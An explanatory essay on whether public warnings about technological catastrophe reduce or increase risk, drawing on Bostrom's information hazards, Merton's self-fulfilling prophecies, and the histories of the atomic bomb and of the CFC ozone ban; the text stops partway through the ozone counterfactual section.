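# Do public warnings about technological catastrophe prevent it or help bring it about?

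## How a warning can help or harm, and how to tell which it did

A public warning about a technology is an open statement that the technology may cause very large harm unless somebody acts. Scientists, engineers and officials have issued such warnings about nuclear weapons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, two-digit dates in old software, engineered germs and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Most of them wanted people to listen and thereby prove the forecast wrong. But a public warning reaches rivals, attackers and voters with other worries as well as the people who could repair the fault. It can therefore lead some listeners to make a disaster less likely and others to make it more likely, and whether it did good overall depends on which effect was larger.

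### Ways a warning helps

The simplest way a warning helps is by telling someone who can fix a fault that it exists. How much this achieves depends on conditions that Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* for a related problem, the publication of research that others could misuse. A warning is redundant if the defenders already knew about the fault. It is worth more if many extra people start work on a solution, if a solution exists, and if the solution is easy to distribute. Software flaws meet nearly all of these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and machines install it over the internet. Some viruses meet few of these conditions. Researchers had still found no vaccine for HIV when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, and doctors can do much less with a warning about a virus like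 that.

Other dangers persist because each firm or country gains by carrying on, even though all would be better off if everyone stopped. Voluntary restraint rarely solves this kind of problem. A warning helps here by creating demand for a law or treaty that binds everyone, as happened with the chemicals called CFCs.

Politicians may need public warnings to push them to spend on prevention. Using American data on natural disasters, government spending and elections, Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that voters reward the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness beforehand. They also estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about 15 dollars of later damage, so an official guided by votes will spend too little on it. But a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, summarised in the 2035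 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, concluded that voters want preparedness funding more than earlier research suggested and that legislators misjudge them. If so, a public warning may work partly by showing legislators that voters already want this funding.

A warning can also build a norm, a shared sense within a profession of what its members do not do. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Although no statute required it, they kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975.

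### Ways a warning harms

Much of the vocabulary for the harms comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, because the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards first by how the information travels. Four of his kinds matter most for public warnings:

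- Data hazard: specific data create the risk. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is an example.
- Idea hazard: a general idea is enough, without the details. Once a capable physicist knows that nuclear fission can drive a bomb, the rest is work.
- Attention hazard: the facts are already public, but talking about them points someone to an especially potent one. A government that keeps discussing its fear of germ attacks gives its enemies a reason to look into germs.
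- Signaling hazard: speaking on a subject affects what people think of the speaker. Serious researchers may avoid a danger that attracts cranks, for fear that others will take them for cranks too.

Bostrom also listed template hazards, where people copy a bad example, and evocation hazards, where vivid wording provokes reactions that dry prose would not.

Attention hazard is the least intuitive of these, because the facts being repeated are already public. Bostrom explains that there are countless ways to do harm, most of them poor, and an attacker has to put effort into finding the good ones. Defenders who work out their own worst weaknesses and discuss them openly have done part of that search for him. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites the germ-warfare programmes of Japan and al-Qaeda as examples, since foreign concern about biological weapons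 reportedly prompted the interest in both cases.

A warning that includes working detail can help attackers directly. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws and found that attackers moved faster after full disclosure than after limited disclosure.

A warning can also start a capability race, in which each side builds a technology faster, and often less carefully, for fear that another will have it first. Anyone who warns that an invention could destroy cities is also saying that it would be powerful. Bostrom's second way of sorting hazards, by their effects, covers this under "enemy hazard", where an opponent grows stronger by learning something, and "competitiveness hazard", where a rival gains an edge without meaning any harm. Competitors can join such a race without wanting a catastrophe, simply because they don't want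 to come second.

False alarms fall outside Bostrom's scheme, which covers only true information. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have occurred, or would have been minor, without any response. It uses up money and effort, and it may make people less willing to believe the next warning. Some false alarms are still useful. In NPR's *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022), Juliette Kayyem, a former official of the US Department of Homeland Security, described an alarm that sent people running to the hills after an undersea earthquake. No tsunami came, but Kayyem considered the alarm a success because it showed that the evacuation system worked. That reasoning applies better to a drill that takes a few hours than to a programme that costs billions.

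Silence can also do harm. Lewis and colleagues point out that people who do not know about a danger are more likely to cause it by accident and less able to respond when someone else causes it on purpose. Late attempts at secrecy can be worse than either warning or silence, because a public quarrel over whether to suppress a finding draws attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

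### Prophecies that change their own outcome

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the general account of how a forecast can alter what it forecasts. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens other depositors, and by the next day the bank has failed. A prediction about people becomes one of the facts they respond to, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not move the comet.

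Another of Merton's examples is closer to technological disaster. Two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps bring war about.

Merton reserved the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that was false at the start. Warnings about technology seldom fit that definition exactly, because the danger may be real but small before anyone mentions it, and the response may then increase it. The looser sense, a prediction that comes true because people acted on it, covers both situations.

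The opposite is a self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that fails because people acted on it. Anyone who issues a warning in good faith is trying to make one. Merton described the effect in 1936, but in 1948 he mentioned it only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy". According to the economics site Econlib, for example, forecasts that population growth would end in mass starvation helped spur the farm research that has since made such starvation unlikely.

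Both effects make it unreliable to judge a warning by whether the disaster happens. Merton observed that when a prophecy fulfils itself, the prophet will cite events as proof of having been right from the beginning, so someone judging by outcomes alone would praise the person who started the bank run. They would also mock the person who prevented the famine, because a prophet looks like a fool when a prophecy defeats itself.

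Emergency planners know a version of this as the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the danger look as if it had never been real. Kayyem's example was the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail when their clocks reached the year 2000. Programmers did a great deal of work, little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the work had been an overreaction. Kayyem took the quiet night as proof that the preparation had succeeded, but a quiet night would also be likely if the danger had been small all along. The paradox explains why people may wrongly dismiss a good warning, but it is not evidence for any particular warning, because someone who raised a false alarm can invoke it just as easily.

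### A small model

A little arithmetic shows why the same kind of warning can be sensible for one danger and reckless for another. Let p be the chance of a disaster over some fixed period if nobody gives the warning. The warning removes a share m of that chance, through repairs, laws and norms. It also adds an amount h, through informed attackers, attracted attention and races. With the warning, the chance of disaster is

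p − (m × p) + h

so the warning helps only if m × p is larger than h.

The following numbers are invented to show how the sum works. In the first case, everyone wants to avoid the accident, and p is 10 percent. The warning removes a fifth of the risk, so m is 20 percent and the gain is 2 percentage points. Nobody is trying to cause the accident, so h is close to zero, and the chance of disaster falls from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

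For a rare deliberate attack, with p at 0.1 percent and m again at 20 percent, the gain is only 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000. An h of 0.02 points would cancel it. If the warning gave the idea to one more group, and that group added 0.05 points, the chance of an attack would rise from 0.1 to 0.13 percent.

| | Accident | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance without a warning (p) | 10% | 0.1% |
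| Share removed by the warning (m) | 20% | 20% |
| Gain (m × p) | 2 points | 0.02 points |
| Added risk that cancels the gain (h) | 2 points | 0.02 points |

The margin for error is a hundred times smaller for the attack, entirely because of the difference in p. When a danger is rare, a warning has little risk to remove, and many people may not yet have thought of the danger. If the warning changes only the chance of the disaster, the size of the disaster multiplies the warning's expected benefit and expected harm equally. Enormous stakes therefore don't by themselves justify warning about very unlikely catastrophes, though people sometimes defend such warnings on that ground. Shevlane and Dafoe make the corresponding point about publishing research, that greater potential harm amplifies the effect of disclosure, whether good or bad.

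A fuller version would subtract the burden of responding. For a false alarm, p was near zero, so there was almost nothing to gain, but the burden remains. Lost trust lowers m for the next warning. If m fell from 20 to 10 percent, the gain in the accident example would drop from 2 percentage points to 1.

h can also be well above zero for accidents. Everyone may want to avoid an explosion at a new kind of plant but still badly want to own such a plant. If the warning convinces rivals that the technology is worth having, they may hurry to build it, which makes accidents more likely.

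Security researchers have long weighed how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) asked why computer experts say there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". He answered with a two-by-two grid. Disclosure in open-source software helps defenders a lot and attackers little, whereas disclosure of military plans does the reverse. Disclosure helps both sides considerably in what Swire called information sharing, and does little for either when the facts are already public. Secrecy also protects less where attackers can probe a defence repeatedly and with little effort, as they can with a firewall, because they will find the weakness anyway.

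That last consideration bears directly on h. Information adds risk only if it reaches somebody who lacked it and can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe place the people who gain most from a publication in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it. For biology, Lewis and colleagues conclude that easily discovered facts are fairly safe to share if the likely attackers are a few sophisticated states, since those states probably have them already. But they also conclude that if the likely attackers are many and unskilled, even an easy insight may be one that most of them would never have reached alone.

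### The unilateralist's curse

The model treats a warning as one person's decision, but often many people know the same dangerous fact and any of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why this leads to too many releases even when everybody means well. Each person makes an imperfect estimate of the good that release would do. Those who expect harm stay quiet, so the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for all. In one of their examples, release would do one unit of harm, and the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of one unit. By their formula, a single person would wrongly release the fact about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one would release it is about half.

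Optimism here means optimism about what a warning will achieve, so the person most frightened of a technology may also be the most optimistic. The opposite problem arises when an initiative needs everyone's consent. A joint statement that requires every signature will fail if the most doubtful member refuses, even when issuing it would do good.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position share their reasoning, discount their own estimate, or accept a group decision such as a majority vote. The microbiologists who paused recombinant DNA research accepted a group decision. Bostrom and colleagues also conceded that much recognised progress began with mavericks whom a vote would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among colleagues with the same security clearance. A reply to the paper, *The Unilateralist’s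 “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on that concession.

### Judging a warning after the fact

The dispute over mavericks depends on historical evidence, which is biased. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember lone initiatives mainly when they turned out well, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more spectacular than the failures. Collections of famous warnings have a similar defect. A warning becomes famous because a disaster, a treaty or a loud argument followed it. There is almost no record of an engineer reporting a fault that colleagues quietly fix, or of someone deciding to say nothing about a weapon that nobody then builds. Counting successes and failures among well-known cases therefore cannot give the success rate of warnings in general.

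The two sides of the model also leave unequal evidence. Repairs and laws leave records such as invoices and minutes, but attackers rarely write down where they got an idea, and those who do may have reasons to lie or boast. For that reason alone, historians will tend to find more evidence of m than of h, although they can also give too much weight to a single surviving document about an attacker's motives.

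The best way to tell whether a warning helped or harmed is to compare similar cases, where they exist. Kayyem compares two nuclear plants in the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Fukushima and Onagawa. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre and was also hit by the tsunami, but its operators had prepared to shut down safely, and did, while Fukushima melted down. The plants differed in other ways too, but the comparison still gives some idea of how much preparation helped. Most warnings about technology have no similar case to compare, so the comparison has to be with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if nobody had given the warning.

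We can judge the effect of a particular warning by asking three questions. The first is what the warner said, and to whom. A private letter to a head of state, a journal article and a television interview reach different people, and a general statement of danger carries a different risk from a set of instructions. The second is what changed afterwards. The useful evidence is a specific change, such as a shift in funding, a new law, or the opening or closing of a laboratory, for which someone involved gave the warning as a reason. The third is what would have happened without the warning. Other people may have been about to publish the same thing, companies may already have been fixing the fault for their own reasons, or an enemy may already have had a programme under way.

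The last question can mislead someone who is still deciding whether to speak. Every researcher in a field may be right to think that somebody else will publish the information soon, but if they all reason that way, it will certainly come out. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should set that excuse aside and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. A historian measuring the effect of one warning, however, must account for what others were about to do.

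## The atomic bomb: a warning that started a weapons programme

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb and that Germany might be working on one. Six years later American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The letter was a private message to a head of state, not a public warning, although people often cite it as a warning that brought about the bomb. Leo Szilard, the physicist behind it, had spent the first months of 1939 trying to keep the underlying science out of print.

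### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

An atomic bomb depends on a chain reaction. A neutron, an uncharged particle, splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. If the split also frees more neutrons, these can split further nuclei. Szilard thought of chain reactions in 1933, five years before chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium splits. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed Szilard's response from letters and cables in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists disliked scientific secrecy on principle. They also thought his reaction was unworkable, and the version he had in mind at the time was.

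News of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and believed the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was more cautious to assume it would work.

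On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He suggested that they might need to stop publishing and promised to send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. The French group had good reason to think Fermi would publish first if they waited. No cable came, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

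Szilard kept trying. Columbia held back its own papers, and on 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

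The French refused. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and they needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They believed the secret was already out, because Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press in February about neutrons that a group in Washington had observed. Those neutrons were a side effect too weak to sustain a chain reaction, but the agency wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Washington one. One group's refusal was enough to defeat the plan, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

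On 22 April *Nature* published a second French paper, which estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the army that the first country to use the new explosive would have an "unsurpassable advantage", according to Weapons and Warfare. Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, wrote separately to the education ministry. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

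This probably gives the April paper too much weight. Popp and de Klerk (2023) write in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* that the German army's head of research told his staff to collect everything on fission as soon as the March results appeared. They also date the expert meeting that followed Joos's letter to 24 April, two days after the April paper came out, so Joos probably hadn't needed that paper to prompt him. Harteck later said he wrote his own letter because he lacked money for research. Keeping the April paper out of print might have delayed the Germans, but they had discovered fission themselves and were already following the research.

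### The letter to Roosevelt

German scientists had alerted their government, and after the April meeting the official in charge of physics research began collecting uranium and, as a precaution, banned exports of uranium compounds. That summer Szilard, who was in America, learned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it now controlled. Stoff recounts in *The “Einstein Letter”* that Szilard thought this could only mean Germany was developing a bomb.

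Szilard visited Einstein on Long Island in mid-July. He first wanted Einstein to write to the Belgian queen mother, because the Belgian Congo was rich in uranium, but they wrote to Roosevelt instead. In the letter, they described the possible bomb, noted that the United States lacked good uranium ore, asked for an official to liaise with the physicists, hinted at a need for money and reported that Czech uranium sales had stopped, according to the Library of Congress (2020).

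The economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October, after war had broken out in Europe. Roosevelt quickly appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, a government physicist, and it met on 21 October. TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first* describes a meeting without urgency. An officer named Adamson suspected that some émigrés wanted government money for private research, and said that morale, not weapons, wins wars. He offered them $6,000 for graphite.

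The committee did little after that. In April 1940 Szilard was still asking it to organise secrecy, and an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. By November 1940 Columbia had a government contract, but only for $40,000.

Many historians credit a British calculation with prompting the real decision to build the bomb. Most physicists had assumed a bomb would need tons of natural uranium. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, estimated that about a kilogram of the rare form uranium-235 would be enough if it were separated from the rest. Their estimate was too low, but it made a bomb that an aircraft could carry seem feasible. In a secret memorandum they told the British government that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon and that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one.

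A committee code-named MAUD studied the idea and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. According to a timeline in The Spokesman-Review, Roosevelt approved an American plan to build one on 9 October 1941, almost exactly two years after Sachs delivered the letter.

### What silence gave away

In 1940 Szilard finally got much of the secrecy he wanted. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper over the idea of secrecy but agreed not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which meant graphite could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper that pointed the way to plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb. Then in June two physicists at Berkeley published a result that was a step toward plutonium, without noticing its importance. After protests,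 American journals agreed, without government involvement, to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them.

The graphite result is the best evidence that withholding information helped. German physicists made their own measurement, probably with impure graphite, and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks Fermi's withheld figure could have led them to take a different approach.

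The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped printing work on fission, and concluded from this gap that those countries were developing nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942, after colleagues and officials had ignored him. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, and Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, judges that the letter was not decisive.

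Spies probably mattered more. The Soviet government had been receiving reports on the British work since September 1941, and its agents obtained the MAUD report itself, according to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Stalin's government ordered scientists to resume uranium research in September 1942. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had earlier urged military work on atomic energy, relying largely on papers published abroad, but it achieved nothing.

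The silence may still have done harm by alerting Soviet intelligence. Shamberg reports that Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific espionage, noticed the missing papers too and told agents in four countries to find the laboratories involved. If that request led them to the British project, secrecy helped expose it. But a well-placed agent might have passed on the MAUD report without being asked.

German scientists seem to have missed the clue. In 1945 the Allies secretly recorded a group of captured German scientists discussing the American bomb. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker could recall only a little contact with American researchers up to 1940. According to Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), this suggests that the two men had no specific intelligence about the project. Werner Heisenberg,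 the best-known physicist on the German side, recalled that someone in the German Foreign Office had contacted him about a year earlier with questions about uranium.

### The bomb Germany did not build

The German army took over the country's uranium research shortly before the war. In December 1941, with the fighting going badly, it decided to concentrate on weapons that could produce results within about nine months, and soon handed the project back to civilian bodies. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, heard the physicists' reports and concluded that Germany would not have a bomb during the war. Germany never began a crash programme, and it gave up the idea of one in the first half of 1942.

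Germany was far from building a bomb, but accounts differ on why. Popp and de Klerk count fewer than a hundred people on the German project and estimate that it cost about a thousandth as much as the American one. They argue that the scientists deliberately avoided success. The historian Mark Walker, who studied about 400 of the project's secret reports, concluded that the scientists did their best, but that a new wonder weapon had low priority while Germany seemed to be winning.

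The Allies learned this late. The Alsos mission, an American-led team that followed the advancing armies to look for German nuclear work, found an unfinished reactor at Haigerloch, some papers on basic physics and little else. Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2024), a fringe work that suggests the German programme may have been more advanced, acknowledges that the public accounts report nothing more. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, seemed convinced by late 1944 that there was no German bomb programme. By then, the fear of a German bomb had continued for more than two years after any real prospect of one had ended.

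The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* records Einstein's later remark that he "would have never lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail. In hindsight, there was very little danger for the letter to remove, but it was not foolish in 1939, when Germany had the discoverers of fission, the Czech uranium mines and an army already interested in the subject.

### How much sooner the letter brought the bomb

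Without the letter, Roosevelt would probably not have appointed a uranium committee in October 1939. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls the letter "vital" for that reason. The $6,000 also bought graphite for Fermi's experiments, which led to the first working reactor in 1942 and eventually to the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The Hiroshima bomb, which used uranium-235, owed more to Frisch and Peierls.

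But the British work did not depend on Einstein. Thomson had responded to the French paper, Frisch and Peierls had made their own calculation, and the MAUD committee would have sent its findings to Washington anyway. The American committee even hindered progress. When the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain in August 1941 to ask why nobody had reacted, he found that Briggs had put the British papers in a safe without showing them to his colleagues.

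The letter therefore probably brought the bomb forward by months rather than years, and possibly not at all. Even a few months could have mattered a great deal, because the first test took place in July 1945 and Japan surrendered in August. A slightly later programme might not have produced a bomb before the war ended.

Shamberg argues that Britain, America and later the Soviet Union started work on nuclear weapons only because of the war and the fear of a German bomb, and that otherwise perhaps nobody would have built them in the twentieth century. If he is right, the programmes depended on that fear but not on the letter, because several people were independently warning their governments.

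The letter is also poor evidence about public warnings. It went to one man who could fund a response and keep it secret, and it gave Germany no information. Open discussion of the danger at the same time had little visible effect on political leaders. On 30 April 1939 a *New York Times* headline read "Scientists Say Bit of Uranium Could Wreck New York". In June the physicist Siegfried Flügge wrote in a German journal that a uranium explosion could resemble a volcanic eruption, and a German newspaper printed a simpler version in August. Army research chiefs discussed the journal article, but Popp and de Klerk find no sign that it excited Nazi leaders.

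Heisenberg later claimed that news of American military funding for atomic research had changed the Nazi government's attitude when war broke out. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* points out that the US government had not yet allocated money for a bomb. If Heisenberg remembered correctly, a false rumour about a rival influenced the Nazi government more than the published science did. But he was speaking after the defeat, when German physicists had good reason to present their work as a reaction to another country's.

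The letter mainly shows how a government may respond to news that an enemy could get a decisive weapon first. Szilard and Einstein were trying to prevent a German monopoly on nuclear weapons, not the weapons themselves, so an American bomb was a natural response. Some people now propose a "Manhattan Project" for AI for similar reasons.

### The warnings of 1945

By the spring of 1945 Germany was collapsing, and some of the scientists who had feared a German bomb began to worry about the American one. Szilard took James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, a memorandum on the danger of an arms race with the Soviet Union. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought that demonstrating the bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage, and that Congress would want to see results for the two billion dollars spent on the project.

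In June a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, signed a report. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, because other countries knew the basic science and could find uranium. The scientists warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control the weapon. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

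The government asked four leading physicists on the project, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, about a demonstration. They replied that they could think of none likely to end the war. In July Szilard tried again with a petition to President Harry Truman, in which seventy project scientists asked him not to use the bomb before Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. They had to send the petition through the army, which ran the project, and it never reached Truman.

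These warnings were private, like the 1939 letter. But that letter had given the president a way to strengthen his country against an enemy, whereas scientists were now asking officials to hold back a nearly finished weapon in the middle of a war, for the sake of an agreement that might never come. The scientists also disagreed among themselves, and secrecy rules kept them from appealing to the public or Congress.

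The arms race came much as the Franck Report had predicted. Stalin had known about the American project for years, yet his main atomic laboratory had only 74 employees in April 1944. Two weeks after Hiroshima he set up a committee with sweeping powers to build a Soviet bomb, and his scientists tested one in August 1949. Over the next decades the two countries built the arsenals that prompted the later warnings of nuclear winter.

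## CFCs and the ozone layer: a warning that led to a working ban

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would slowly destroy the ozone layer. Unlike the atomic scientists of 1945, whom secrecy rules had kept from appealing to the public, they were free to speak openly, and within months they were calling for a ban. In 1987 governments agreed to halve production of the gases, and they have since ended almost all of it.

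### How a harmless gas destroys ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists for General Motors developed them around 1930 to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when a refrigerator leaked. CFCs are not poisonous, do not burn and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers later used them to push hairspray out of cans, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean electronics.

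Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland worked out what happens when CFCs get there:

1. A CFC molecule escapes from a can or a refrigerator. Rain does not wash it out, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it down. Molina and Rowland estimated that it could last 40 to 150 years.
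2. Air currents eventually carry it into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light is much stronger there and knocks a chlorine atom loose.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then react with another ozone molecule. One atom can destroy tens of thousands before it ends up in a compound that leaves the stratosphere.

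The slow first step made an early warning valuable, because by the time anyone could measure the damage, decades' worth of CFCs would already be in the air and no one could remove them.

### The first bans

Other scientists were close to the same conclusion. James Lovelock, a British chemist, had measured CFCs in the air over remote oceans, but wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone at the University of Michigan had independently worked out how chlorine destroys ozone, but they were considering chlorine from rockets and volcanoes. Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as a source of the chlorine, including those in the aerosol sprays found in most American bathrooms.

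Their paper got little attention until September 1974, when they presented the work at a chemistry conference and told reporters that the releases should stop. The story reached front pages, and Congress held hearings before the end of the year. Shoppers acted faster than Congress. Richard Benedick, later the chief American negotiator on ozone, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that American demand for aerosol sprays fell by more than half. In 1975 the manufacturer S. C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and Oregon passed a state ban. Voluntary restraint went unusually far here because people gave up so little by switching to products like roll-on deodorant, which works about as well as a spray.

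The industry campaigned against the warning. DuPont, the largest producer, took out newspaper advertisements in 1975 promising to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a hazard, while arguing that no such evidence existed. Aerosol companies sponsored an American tour by Richard Scorer, a British meteorologist who dismissed the theory as a scare. Industry spokesmen also blamed volcanoes for the chlorine. But the producers also paid for serious atmospheric research, some of which supported Molina and Rowland.

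In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the basic chemistry. It estimated that if CFC releases continued at the current rate, they would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone, with a range of 2 to 20 percent. It advised the government to wait up to two years before regulating. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans.

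The European Community only asked its members to cut aerosol use by 30 percent from its 1976 level. European officials could read the same papers, but Britain and France had large CFC producers and far less public alarm. The comparison is rough, since the countries differed in other ways, but it suggests that the science alone would not have led to the American ban without public pressure. The ban is the clearest effect of the warning itself, because it came seven years before anyone reported visible damage.

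### A lull, then a hole

Spray cans had accounted for about half of American CFC use, and world production fell for several years. Then other uses grew, especially car air conditioning, foam and circuit board cleaning. By 1987 production of the two main CFCs was roughly back to its 1974 peak.

Meanwhile, the danger seemed to be shrinking. The National Academy raised its estimate of eventual ozone loss to 16.5 percent in 1979, then lowered it to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 percent in 1984, as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed broader limits on CFCs in 1980 but did not pursue them under President Ronald Reagan. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. By then, a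 reasonable person could have concluded that the warning had been close to a false alarm.

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that the ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply. Their records went back to the 1950s, and the average for October, early spring in Antarctica, had dropped from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. A hundred Dobson units is a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure, so the layer had thinned from about three millimetres to two. An American satellite had also recorded the losses, but the software flagged such low readings as suspect, and NASA scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared.

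No model had predicted the hole. The usual reactions could not explain it, because most chlorine in the stratosphere is in compounds that do not destroy ozone. In 1986 the chemist Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that reactions on polar clouds release the chlorine from these compounds. According to the American weather agency NOAA (2026), a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica each winter, clouds form in that air, and chlorine and bromine interact with the cloud particles in ways that make ozone destruction possible. The destruction begins when sunlight returns in spring. Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemicals, but the damage came sooner than they expected and in a different place.

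### From half to nearly all

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. They also agreed to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries got ten more years to comply. Members also agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and they could later tighten the schedules by vote, without negotiating a new treaty.

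That last provision turned out to be essential, because CFCs last so long that a 50 percent cut would have let chlorine in the stratosphere keep rising. Within weeks of the signing, scientists released results from research aircraft that had flown into the hole. Ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose, which left little doubt about the cause. In March 1988 an international panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere as well, and DuPont announced the same month that it would stop making CFCs.

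In 1990, governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the deadline for industrial countries to 1996. Developing countries followed in 2010. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026.

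### The world avoided

Atmospheric scientists have tried to calculate what would have happened otherwise. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2009, using a model that links the chemistry of the atmosphere to its winds, temperature and sunlight. They assumed that nobody ever regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and that production grew by 3 percent a year. In this simulated world:

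- By 2020, 17 percent of the world's ozone has gone, compared with 1980.
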